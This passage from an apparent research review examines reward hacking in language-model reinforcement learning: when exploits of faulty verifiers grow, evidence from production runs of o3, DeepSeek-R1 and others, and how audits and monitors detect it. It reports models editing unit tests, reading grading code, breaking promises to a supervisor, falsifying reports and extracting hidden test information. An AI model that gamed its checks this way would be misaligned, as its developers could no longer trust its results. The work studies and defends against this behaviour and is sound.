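| GRPO | 0.003 | −7.7 | +86.9 |
| Exact gradient, no Adam | 0.3 | −7.7 | +86.7 |

In every row, the hack share ended higher when all prompts accepted the wrong answer than when only one did. But runs with the same verifier and starting model could end with less exploitation than they began with, or with almost nothing but exploitation. This difference would not have shown up in the verifier reward, which ended at 0.987 or higher in every run where all prompts accepted the wrong answer.

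With GRPO at the learning rate chosen by verifier reward, the hack share rose above its initial value once the verifier accepted the wrong answer on about 27% of prompts. Without Adam, the figure was 7%. These numbers are specific to this small model and should not carry over to language models, but they show that the optimizer can change which false positives grow.

Adam can also let a false positive overtake a correct answer that started ahead, which exact gradient ascent cannot do on an isolated prompt. At a learning rate of 0.01, even a wrong answer accepted on one prompt became more common, and accuracy in that condition fell to 27.5%.

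A strong KL penalty brought training back to the baseline, as the theory predicts. This was harmful when each wrong answer passed the verifier on only one prompt, because training without the penalty was already suppressing those answers. At a penalty weight of 0.3, the hack share stayed at its starting value and accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 97.8% without the penalty.

### When the hack share grows

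Moya and colleagues derive a more general condition. It applies to any policy that follows the exact gradient of verifier reward, as long as the verifier accepts all correct responses. They divide responses into correct ones (G), false positives (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, s is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the group's log-probability fastest. With p for acceptance and q for the pooled hack share,

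rate of change of log(q/(1 − q)) = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|²]

The hack share grows exactly when the quantity in square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive if changing the weights to favour correct responses over rejected ones also favours false positives over correct responses. The second term, hack bias, arises because false positives contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses. It is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so exploitation can reinforce itself. Negative leakage can outweigh the bias and prevent this.

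Growth in the hack share does not necessarily reduce true reward, since acceptance is rising too. True reward falls while verifier reward rises when

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

Suppose 60% of responses pass, 30% of those are false positives (the hack share), and the pass rate is rising by 1 percentage point per step. If the hack share stayed constant, the percentage of responses that are correct would rise by 0.7 points per step. If the hack share is also rising by 2 points per step, that subtracts 1.2 points, so the percentage correct falls by 0.5 points per step.

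Substituting the growth rate into this condition gives

q × [leakage + hack bias] > (1 − p) |D|²

where D is the average direction for accepted responses minus the direction for rejected ones. The right-hand side shrinks as acceptance approaches 1. If the hack share is still growing and the differences between the groups' directions stay roughly constant, true reward must eventually start to fall. It can therefore rise and then fall in a run where exploitation has gained ground from the first step.

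Moya and colleagues produced this pattern in a simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of the policy's responses, and the hack share had to exceed 25% to grow. Three runs used the same verifier and response features but different initial hack shares. With an initial share of 10%, true reward rose throughout. With 30%, it rose and then fell, although the hack share grew throughout. With 50%, it fell from the start.

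The middle run fits the rise-and-fall claim but contradicts the low-share claim. The peak came when acceptance had little room left to rise, and the policy didn't switch from learning the task to exploiting the verifier at that point.

The wrong answers that the verifier rejects also affect the timing. Moya and colleagues kept the initial hack share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. When the rejected responses resembled the correct ones, true reward rose briefly and then fell. When their features were between those of the correct responses and the false positives, it rose for longer before falling. When they resembled the false positives, it never fell during the run, because training against the rejected responses also made the false positives less likely. A verifier that catches most instances of an error may therefore give some protection against the instances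 it misses.

### An equal start in a language model

Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Every prompt included a hint that ended in the correct two digits but was wrong before that, so the model could pass the check by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% correct examples, 30% false positives and 40% examples that the verifier would reject.

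After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but 2.2% were correct. The model was capable of doing the task, since it reached 97.2% accuracy when Moya and colleagues audited every accepted response and added a correction against the false positives.

This comes close to a fair test, where the policy starts out giving both kinds of accepted response at similar rates, which the experiments on language-model judges lacked. The exploit won easily, and copying a hint is simpler than applying the rules, so the result counts against the idea that policies generally learn a task first because it is easier than the exploit. However, equal numbers of training examples do not guarantee equal rates in the model's own responses, and a small model may have learned to copy more reliably than to follow the rules before GRPO began.

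An agent can learn simpler strategies first even when the reward is accurate. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that learned to find cheese on a grid. In about a third of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it was equally likely to be anywhere on the grid. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed for the top-left region by way of the cheese if possible, and only later went directly to the cheese. Each stage was more complex than the last and earned more reward. If an exploit is simple and earns much of the reward, a similar progression would lead a policy to learn the exploit before the task.

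### A race between an exploit and a skill

A simplified calculation shows how a rare exploit can take over late. This is an illustration, not a model fitted to any of the experiments. Suppose the policy uses one of two strategies. The exploit always passes, and an honest attempt to solve the problem passes with a fixed probability s. The exploit's initial share of responses is h₀, and training uses multiplicative updates at rate r. The log-odds of the exploit then grow at the constant rate r(1 − s), and it reaches half of all responses at

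t = ln((1 − h₀)/h₀) / (r(1 − s))

With h₀ = 0.001, this takes 8.6/r if honest attempts pass 20% of the time and 69/r if they pass 90% of the time. The exploit starts out equally rare and is equally reliable in both cases, but it takes eight times as long to spread when the policy is good at the task. This is consistent with the baseline result, which compares individual accepted responses, because the exploit gains here only from the honest attempts that fail.

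If the policy improves during training, it can learn the task before the exploit takes over. The exploit reaches half only if r times the accumulated failure rate (1 − s added up over training) reaches ln((1 − h₀)/h₀), which is 6.9 for h₀ = 0.001. If the failure rate starts at 80% and declines exponentially at rate k, it adds up to 0.8/k over unlimited training, so the exploit never reaches half if k is greater than about 0.116r. But if the failure rate levels off above zero, as it does when some problems remain out of reach, the total keeps growing and the exploit eventually takes over. In the LeetCode experiment, capping the number of rewarded solutions would have kept the failure rate higher for longer.

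The calculation assumes that training reinforces even a very rare exploit at every step, but in practice the policy has to sample the exploit first. With 256 responses per step, an exploit with a share of 0.001 of responses appears on average about once every four steps, and one with a share of 0.000001 about once every 4,000. Under the formula, the second takes only twice as long to spread as the first, which greatly understates the delay.

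Ordinary policy gradients depend more strongly on the starting share, because they barely reinforce a rare strategy. With a separate score for each strategy, the exploit's log-odds grow at

2 × learning rate × h(1 − h)(1 − s)

where h is its current share. The table gives the time to reach half under both rules. The units differ between the last two columns, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.

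| Initial share of exploit | Honest success rate | Multiplicative updates (units of 1/r) | Policy gradient (units of 1/learning rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 5.7 | 68 |
| 1% | 90% | 46 | 541 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 8.6 | 633 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 69 | 5,064 |

Making the exploit ten times rarer multiplies the time to onset by 1.5 under multiplicative updates and by about nine under policy gradients. The policy-gradient result is close to what Lyu and colleagues observed with language-model judges, where halving a false positive's exposure roughly doubled the time to onset. However, the wait for the policy to sample the exploit would produce a similar pattern, so the match does not show whether the delay comes mainly from that wait or from the policy-gradient updates.

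A higher success rate on the task, s, slows the exploit's growth, but dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, weakens this effect. While the exploit is rare, the standard deviation is about √(s(1 − s)), or 0.4 when s is 20% and 0.3 when it is 90%. Raising s from 20% to 90% therefore slows the exploit's growth sixfold with this division, compared with eightfold without it.

In the illustration, all problems are also equally hard and the exploit is fully formed from the start. Real policies can learn an exploit on hard problems and then apply it to easy ones they could have solved. They can also improve an unreliable exploit, which increases its advantage during training.

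An exploit that works across many tasks also has an advantage over skills that each help with only a few. *Physics of RL* studies a toy model in which a policy can either reason about what will earn reward or simply behave in ways that earn it. Reasoning about reward took over, however rare it was at first, if training included enough different environments. The boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line when the strategy's initial frequency and the number of environments were plotted on logarithmic scales. In such a model, a low starting frequency delays a general exploit less as training becomes more varied.

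### Features that spread because they accompany success

A feature of the policy's responses can also become more common although the verifier gives it no credit. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. They treat the policy's responses as the population and each update as a generation:

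change in average trait = Cov(w, T) + mean(w × ΔT)

T is the amount of the trait in a response, and w is the response's new probability divided by its old one. The first term measures selection, which raises the average if responses with more of the trait become more likely. The second term measures changes in the trait score of a given response. It is zero for any trait that can be read from the text, such as the presence of a phrase, because updating the model does not change the response's text.

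Suppose 40% of responses pass, and a phrase appears in 30% of those that pass and 10% of those that fail. It then appears in 18% of all responses. If an update raises the pass rate to 50% but leaves the 30% and 10% unchanged, the phrase appears in 20% of all responses. It has spread only because it was more common in responses that pass.

Soubki and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice arithmetic questions in which the user suggested one of four answers. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 100 updates, either with no suggestions or with suggestions that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and then tested whether wrong suggestions changed the models' answers. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Wrong suggestions had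 almost no effect on the other models.

The verifier made no errors in this experiment, so a correct answer copied from a suggestion was not a false positive. But the policy still learned to copy suggestions, a shortcut that failed when they were wrong. The race described above offers a possible explanation, since copying could spread if it was right more often than the model's own attempts. Copying a suggestion that is right 25% of the time offers little advantage, because it is no better than guessing among four options.

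The same process could explain why rare trigger phrases spread along with correct working in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs, where learning the task led to the exploit.

Features inside a model can also spread this way. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features of a 2-billion-parameter model's internal activations while training it on school mathematics problems. Features that initially accompanied correct answers generally became stronger, and those that accompanied wrong answers generally became weaker. Most of this change happened within about five steps, but accuracy on the training problems continued to improve afterwards. Features correlated with correct or wrong answers can therefore change in strength before the policy has finished learning the task, although this experiment lasted only 20 steps and did not identify what the features represented.

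The Price equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. In the experiment with suggestions, the final average error was below 0.033 on a scale where 1 means that the suggestion fully determines the answer. However, calculating w requires the probabilities from the updated model, so the equation can explain a change after an update but cannot by itself forecast when an exploit will take over. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework intended to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can act on the cause.

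## Reward hacking across large production training runs

Developers of frontier models rarely publish how true reward changes during training, let alone a hack share. Researchers could repeat the small coding experiments that measured onsets, using other seeds and problems, but a production run is much larger, may happen only once, and can combine many tasks and verifiers. Public evidence about when hacking begins in production runs is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from developers' decisions about training and from tests of models saved partway through.

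### DeepSeek's limit on preference rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model from a language model with 671 billion parameters. The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, fixed rules scored answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, and an extra reward encouraged the model to use one language. DeepSeek added general requests, scored by learned reward models, only for the last 400 steps, because it had found that longer training on these models' preference scores could lead to reward hacking.

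The evidence was a run in which scores from the helpfulness reward model rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. This differs from the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, because a helpfulness model does not measure skill at contest programming. Training on general requests might have displaced coding skill even if the highly scored answers were helpful. Ruling that out would require trusted judgements of the same answers that the reward model scored.

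The journal version of the work, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), compares benchmark scores before and after the whole second stage.

| Benchmark | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | General requests (% of comparisons won) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult general requests (% of comparisons won) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
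| Codeforces | Contest programming (rating) | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics (% correct) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| C-SimpleQA | Factual questions in Chinese (% correct) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

The finished model was clearly better at contest programming. But the scores show only the net change over all 1,700 steps, so a large rise during the first 1,300 could outweigh a smaller fall during the last 400. The biggest percentage gains came on the two benchmarks where a language model picks the better response. Some of those gains could reflect response features that both such judges and DeepSeek's reward models favour.

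A schedule like this can make exploitation look late when it is not. If the policy had started exploiting a reward model at step 1,500, it would have been 88% of the way through the stage but would have trained against that verifier for only 200 steps. It would also have learned much of its mathematics and coding by then, because DeepSeek trained those first.

DeepSeek also used a KL penalty, but gave it a small weight and, in the first stage of reinforcement learning, replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore discouraged the policy from changing quickly but did not keep it near its starting point. Unlike this kind of penalty, limiting the number of steps on the preference reward restricts the policy's total exposure to that reward.

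### Teaching a model what the verifier wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from one production run, all taken from the part that trained capabilities, without safety training. The aim was to find out how far the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about what the verifier (the "grader" in the paper) would reward. The paper calls this dependence reward-seeking. Ordinary tests cannot detect it, because a model that follows the verifier and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the verifier rewards what the developers intended.

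The researchers therefore made the verifier's preferences conflict with the users'. They trained two copies of the same checkpoint, each on about 20 million tokens of invented documents such as memos, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the verifier preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. No document showed a model acting on the preferences, because a copy trained on such an example could simply have imitated it.

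Both copies then wrote code. Let R₁ be the rate of comprehensions when the verifier supposedly prefers them, and R₂ the rate when it supposedly prefers loops. The difference R₁ − R₂ is positive if the model sides with the verifier. A rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues compare log-odds:

gap = log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂))

Rates of 70% and 40%, for example, give a gap of about 1.25.

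Describing only the verifier's preference would leave the result ambiguous, because a model might infer that users share that preference and write comprehensions to please them. If the prompt stated the preference, a capable model might recognize the test and respond with whatever it thinks the testers want.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the verifier, users or OpenAI's leadership. In most cases the gaps pointed to the party that the version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the verifier on three of the four sets of tasks.

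### A growing tendency to side with the verifier

Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each o3 checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the verifier, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favored the verifier more than earlier ones did, whichever authority it was paired with. Preferences among the other three authorities changed comparatively little.

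The increase was clearest on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise. It was smaller and less certain on coding tasks with a moral dilemma and on practical programming exercises in which the model acted as an agent.

Better recall of the documents could produce a similar pattern. If an early checkpoint slightly favoured the verifier, a later one with better recall would show a larger gap even if its preference had not changed. Comparing users with European Union law would not reveal this effect, because the gap for a model with no preference between them would stay near zero however well it remembered the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations and found that none accounted for the increase.

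They also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned that the verifier rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when verifier rewarded completion (%) | Broke promise when verifier rewarded honesty (%) | Gap in log-odds |
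|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Documents saying that the verifier rewarded completion therefore changed little, while those saying that it rewarded honesty nearly eliminated promise-breaking. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length. In a second task, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator, the difference between the copies also widened over training.

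### Why this is not a hack share

Højmark and colleagues measured a model's disposition to follow the verifier rather than its hack share. In their style tests, comprehensions and loops are equally correct, so a model can follow the verifier every time without producing a false positive. A strongly reward-seeking policy would have a hack share of zero on tasks where the verifier accepts only correct answers. Conversely, a policy that had learned always to skip difficult tests could have a high hack share without representing the verifier.

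The measures were also only loosely related in two models from the nonprofit Redwood Research, both of which had learned to edit unit tests during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. On short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the verifier rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to hack. In Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, it rose only from 2 to 15, so the Kimi model that had learned to hack showed less reward-seeking than the original gpt-oss-120b. The comparison between families is rough because the documents described OpenAI's verifier and leadership, and so may be a poor fit for Kimi.

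The o3 results therefore don't show whether skill or exploitation came first. The policy could have exploited some verifiers before this disposition grew, or the disposition could have grown on tasks with accurate verifiers and led to exploitation elsewhere. Four checkpoints are also too few to date an onset precisely, and they all come from one run. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden increase in the gap might warn developers of emerging reward hacking, but nobody has yet shown that the increase would come early enough.

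### Other signs from production training

In other tests, Højmark and colleagues found that both early and late o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grading code, in up to a third of samples on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. On those tasks, the two checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the verifier at nearly the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. On a wider range of tasks, however, OpenAI researchers found that reasoning about scoring and oversight increased during capabilities training of o3 and newer models. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. Whether the behaviour seems to arrive late therefore depends partly on which tasks researchers use.

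Anthropic's reports on its own models, which Højmark and colleagues summarize, are similarly mixed. Outputs from early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 already included speculation about what a grader would check. In Claude Fable 5, internal activations differed between environments that were easier and harder to hack, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, training reward fell. The representation had evidently helped the model earn reward, but the lost reward could have come from correct responses, false positives or both.

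More direct signs of cheating also appear in production training. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which frontier reasoning models trained on coding tasks wrote in their reasoning that they intended to hack the reward. Such statements help separate deliberate cheating from mistakes. To tell whether the policy learned the task before it learned to cheat, a developer would also need to know how often the statements preceded accepted wrong answers and how well the policy could do the task at the time.

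Comparisons between released models are even weaker evidence about timing within a run. METR, an independent evaluator, recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model tested in the same setup. A newer model may differ from an older one in its starting weights, its training tasks and the amount of reinforcement learning it received. Every generation could begin exploiting verifiers at the same point, such as step 100, with later ones doing so on more tasks.

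A released model has also usually been through further training. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that the released o3 scored lower than two checkpoints from its capabilities training, and tentatively attributes the difference to later safety training. A low rate of hacking in a released model could therefore follow a high rate earlier in training, and a high rate could have begun at any point.

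### More varied training

Production runs also use more kinds of tasks than most experiments. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that this variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Trait Selection Decomposition, Apollo Research's framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, could help test this in real runs.

Variety could matter because it spreads training across more environments. Suppose a policy produces 100,000 responses during training, split evenly among its environments. It produces 10,000 responses in each if there are ten environments, but only 100 in each if there are 1,000. A skill that helps in just one environment gets a hundredth as much practice with 1,000 environments as with ten, but a strategy that helps everywhere can still be reinforced by any of the 100,000 responses.

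The same reasoning applies to useful general skills. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic probably carries over to many environments and is not reward-seeking. A greater variety of environments should therefore favour general strategies over narrow ones, but those strategies need not be exploits. How quickly reward-seeking spreads would depend on how well it transfers and how easily the policy can learn what each environment requires.

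Variety could still affect when exploitation begins. A policy might learn to reason about verifiers on tasks where they are accurate, which would not increase its hack share. If developers later added a task with a faulty verifier, that policy could find the fault much sooner than a policy without the habit.

### Four explanations for a late hack

A hack may appear late in a production run because the intended skill was easier to learn than the exploit, the policy rarely sampled the exploit, the exploit itself required skill, or the training tasks changed. Developers could tell these explanations apart by repeating the run with one change at a time.

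| Explanation | Change to the run | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The skill was easier | Start with correct responses and false positives equally common | The policy still improves at the task first |
| The exploit was rare | Make the exploit more common without changing skill | Exploitation starts earlier |
| The exploit required skill | Improve the relevant skill before the run | Exploitation starts earlier |
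| The tasks changed | Introduce the faulty task or verifier earlier | Exploitation moves with it |

The idea that skill is generally easier to learn than an exploit has the least support. In the experiment by Moya and colleagues, which came closest to giving the two an equal start, copying a wrong hint beat learning the rules. There is better evidence that exploitation starts later because exploits are rare, since Lyu and colleagues could predict when it began from how often the policy produced an exploit and how often the judge accepted it.

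Other exploits appear late because the policy cannot yet carry them out. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol placed exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. To do this, a model has to recognize that a submission can return useful information, write code that extracts it, and use the result in a later attempt. Giving an empty answer to a weak judge requires none of these skills. If the policy fails at the exploit even when told to attempt it, as Wang and colleagues' policy often did with the required format, lack of skill at least partly explains the delay.

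Skills can take thousands of steps to develop in production training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with rule-based rewards alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the word "wait", which often marked the model reconsidering its reasoning, was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. An exploit that depended on similar self-correction might not appear in a 400-step experiment, even if the verifier would have accepted it from the start.

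Improving skill can therefore make exploitation start earlier or later. A more skilled policy is better at carrying out a difficult exploit, but it also produces more correct responses, which reduce the exploit's advantage. Only the second effect matters much for a simple exploit such as replacing a test function. If the exploit requires several steps of planning, a more capable policy could start using it sooner, even though it solves more of the problems honestly.

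Changing the tasks during training can hide all of these effects. On a standard set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Zero quickly reached 90% to 95% accuracy at the easier levels, while its accuracy at the hardest level rose gradually from about 55% to 90%. If a developer replaces mastered problems with harder ones, correct responses become scarce again and a false positive receives a larger advantage. Exploitation might then begin shortly after the change, thousands of steps into training. To compare such a run with a small experiment, a developer would have to count steps from the policy's first encounter with each task and verifier, and measure its skill on the task at that point.

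## Stopping early and choosing a checkpoint

If true reward rises before it falls, a developer gets the best model by stopping at the peak. Verifier reward usually keeps climbing past that point, so the developer needs other information to find the peak. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule for small decision problems. The rule uses a limit on how wrong the verifier can be.

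### A stopping rule from geometry

Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. The achievable frequencies form a solid shape with flat faces. Training moves the policy through this shape in the direction that raises verifier reward fastest. If the angle between the verifier's reward and the true reward is less than 90°, both rise at first. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, which may lower true reward.

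Suppose a policy starts by dividing its time equally among useful work, an exploit and doing nothing. The verifier gives a reward of 1 for work, 1.2 for the exploit and 0 for doing nothing, but only work counts toward true reward. Training first replaces idle time with both work and the exploit, so true reward rises from 0.33 to 0.45. Once the idle time has run out, the exploit can grow only by replacing work, and true reward falls to zero.

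The stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training should stop when

gain in verifier reward / distance moved < sin θ × |R|

where |R| is the length of the verifier's reward vector, and also the gain per unit of distance when the policy moves straight in that direction. If the policy has turned by an angle φ from that direction, the least favourable true reward lies θ away on the other side, at an angle of φ + θ to the policy's movement. It starts to fall when φ + θ passes 90°, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. With a limit of 30°, training should stop once the gain per unit of distance has fallen by half.

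In the example, the rate of gain drops to 16% of its initial value when the idle time runs out. The rule therefore stops at the peak for any limit above about 9°, and the actual angle is 69°. A developer who trusted the verifier to within 5° would keep training until true reward reached zero.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grid worlds, randomly generated problems and tree-shaped ones. Without it, true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In the rest, stopping early could only have reduced true reward. With a valid limit, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is this large because the rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the limit would fall, even if most of the others would keep rising.

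Applying the rule to a language model would require estimating how far the policy has moved across all the text it might produce. It would also require estimating θ, which takes trusted judgements of true reward or strong assumptions about the verifier.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Other rules need outside information too. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone cannot reveal accepted errors by comparing two runs with the same starting policy, verifier and random choices. Every accepted response is correct in one run, while some are wrong in the other. Both policies produce the same first response, get the same reward and receive the same update, and this repeats at every later step. The two records are therefore identical, so an alarm based on them must go off in both runs or in neither.

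Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong is not enough to identify them. Suppose the accepted responses fall into two groups, A and B, and either A is correct and B is wrong, or the reverse. The records are again identical in both cases, so any verdict a monitor gives on a response is wrong in one of them.

The same swap applies to choosing a checkpoint, although Moya and colleagues do not extend it to this case. Suppose group A falls from 50% of responses at step 100 to 30% at step 200, while group B rises from 20% to 60%, so verifier reward rises from 70% to 90%. Step 100 is better if A is the correct group, and step 200 is better if B is. A rule that uses only the record picks the same checkpoint in both cases, so it is not guaranteed to find the best one.

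Such a rule may still work in a particular run. The proof also does not apply if a developer knows something about the task that rules out one of the worlds, for example that an empty answer is never correct.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did no better than early stopping. The proof applies to the penalty too, because it also contains no information about correctness and can only limit how much the policy changes. Moya and colleagues show that the false-positive rate can differ from the starting policy's by at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore allows a change of 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 2 nats allows any change.

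### How many responses to audit

Audits supply the missing information. If a fraction q of accepted responses are false positives, the chance of finding none in n audits is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of accepted responses are false positives, 59 audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same chance takes 14 audits if the share is 20%, and 299 if it is 1%. These figures assume a random sample of accepted responses. Responses to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together, so auditing several of them provides less information than auditing the same number from different prompts.

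The grader's mistakes matter more when false positives are rare. If the grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct responses, auditing 59 responses from a checkpoint with no false positives would still turn up at least one apparent false positive about 70% of the time. Zhang's unit-test audits had this problem because faults in the extra tests made correct programs look wrong.

Finding a false positive also does not show that exploitation is growing or that true reward has peaked. To choose between two checkpoints, a developer has to compare their accuracy. If both are near 60% and the developer audits 400 responses from each, the standard error of the difference is

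√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.035

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 7 percentage points. The test would detect a true difference of 7 points only about half the time, and the difference would have to be nearly 10 points to be detected 80% of the time. This many audits can catch a collapse but would miss a slow decline of a point or two. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,600 audits per checkpoint.

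Two changes make the comparison more precise. If the verifier rarely rejects correct responses, the developer can audit only accepted responses and multiply the fraction that are correct by the acceptance rate, which is already in the logs. With 90% acceptance, this reduces the margin from 6.8 points to 5.9. The developer can also use the same 400 prompts for both checkpoints, which helps more than the first change if most outcomes stay the same. If 15% of the prompts change between right and wrong, the margin is about 3.8 points.

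### Picking the best of many checkpoints

Choosing the highest-scoring of many checkpoints introduces a bias known as the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains that the top candidate's observed performance is too high on average, because a candidate is more likely to come out on top if random error raised its score. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60% and the developer audits 400 separate responses from each. Each score has a standard error of 2.45 points, and the highest of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high. The chosen checkpoint would therefore appear, on average, to have an accuracy of 64.6%, though it is no better than the others.

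When the checkpoints do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest, which for scores from fresh samples is

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the fraction of their variance that comes from real differences between checkpoints, and κ is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per checkpoint. If the true accuracies of the 20 checkpoints have a standard deviation of 2 points, then σ is about 3.2 and h² is 0.4. The top-scoring checkpoint would then score 5.9 points above the mean on average, of which 2.4 are real and 3.5 are luck.

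Selection is still worthwhile in this example because the chosen checkpoint is 2.4 points above average. But the developer should audit that checkpoint again on fresh responses before reporting its accuracy. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) shows that the bias grows with the number of candidates and tends to build up over a series of selections. Testing more checkpoints therefore makes the winning score less trustworthy unless each checkpoint also gets more audits.

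Stopping at the first drop in the audited score can end training while true accuracy is still rising. If true accuracy rises by 1 point between checkpoints and the developer audits 400 responses from each, the audited score will fall about 39% of the time. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints, or waiting for several low scores in a row, reduces false alarms but delays the response to a real decline.

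### Signals that cost less than audits

Several methods look for signs that a policy has peaked or will soon start exploiting its verifier. One, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, estimates how likely a model is to produce exploits that are still very rare in its outputs. The table lists what each method depends on and its main result.

| Signal | When it is available | What it depends on | Result |
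|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of stronger judges (Mahmoud and colleagues) | During training | The panel not sharing the training judge's errors | Levelled off with the weak judge while training reward rose |
| Self-internalization gap (Mahmoud and colleagues) | During training | The policy understanding the rubric | Peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in all four runs |
| Agent that reads training logs (Wang and colleagues) | Once exploitation is visible | The exploit being recognizable in the text | Median onset error of 6.5 steps in six runs, with one error of 82 |
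| SimHack (Deng and colleagues) | Before training | Earlier runs on the same problems and a way to detect hacks | 11.3% error in the median onset |
| Exploit likelihood (EleutherAI) | Early in training | Examples of the exploit | Separated all 16 test cases correctly |

The panel of judges is the most direct substitute for an audit. Each member agreed with human medical and science graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. But adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones would.

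A held-out checker can share the training verifier's omissions too. Arunkumar and colleagues found that leaving one rule out of their exact access-control checker changed 10% of all decisions, and that no audit could detect the error without the complete rules.

The self-internalization gap uses no outside judge. Mahmoud and colleagues put the scoring rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same responses with and without the rubric:

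gap = mean log-probability per token without the rubric − mean log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it gives when it can see the rubric. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The training judge's score peaked at or next to the final checkpoint in every run, so using it to decide when to stop would have meant training to the end or nearly to the end.

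An error of 100 steps may be tolerable when the decline is slow. In the medical run with the weak judge, stopping 100 steps after the HealthBench peak would have lost about a tenth of the gain if the decline was steady. But Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting. Any flaw in the rubric also affects the gap. With the strong judge, the gap kept moving towards zero until training ended, even though judges who did not use the rubric preferred the untrained model.

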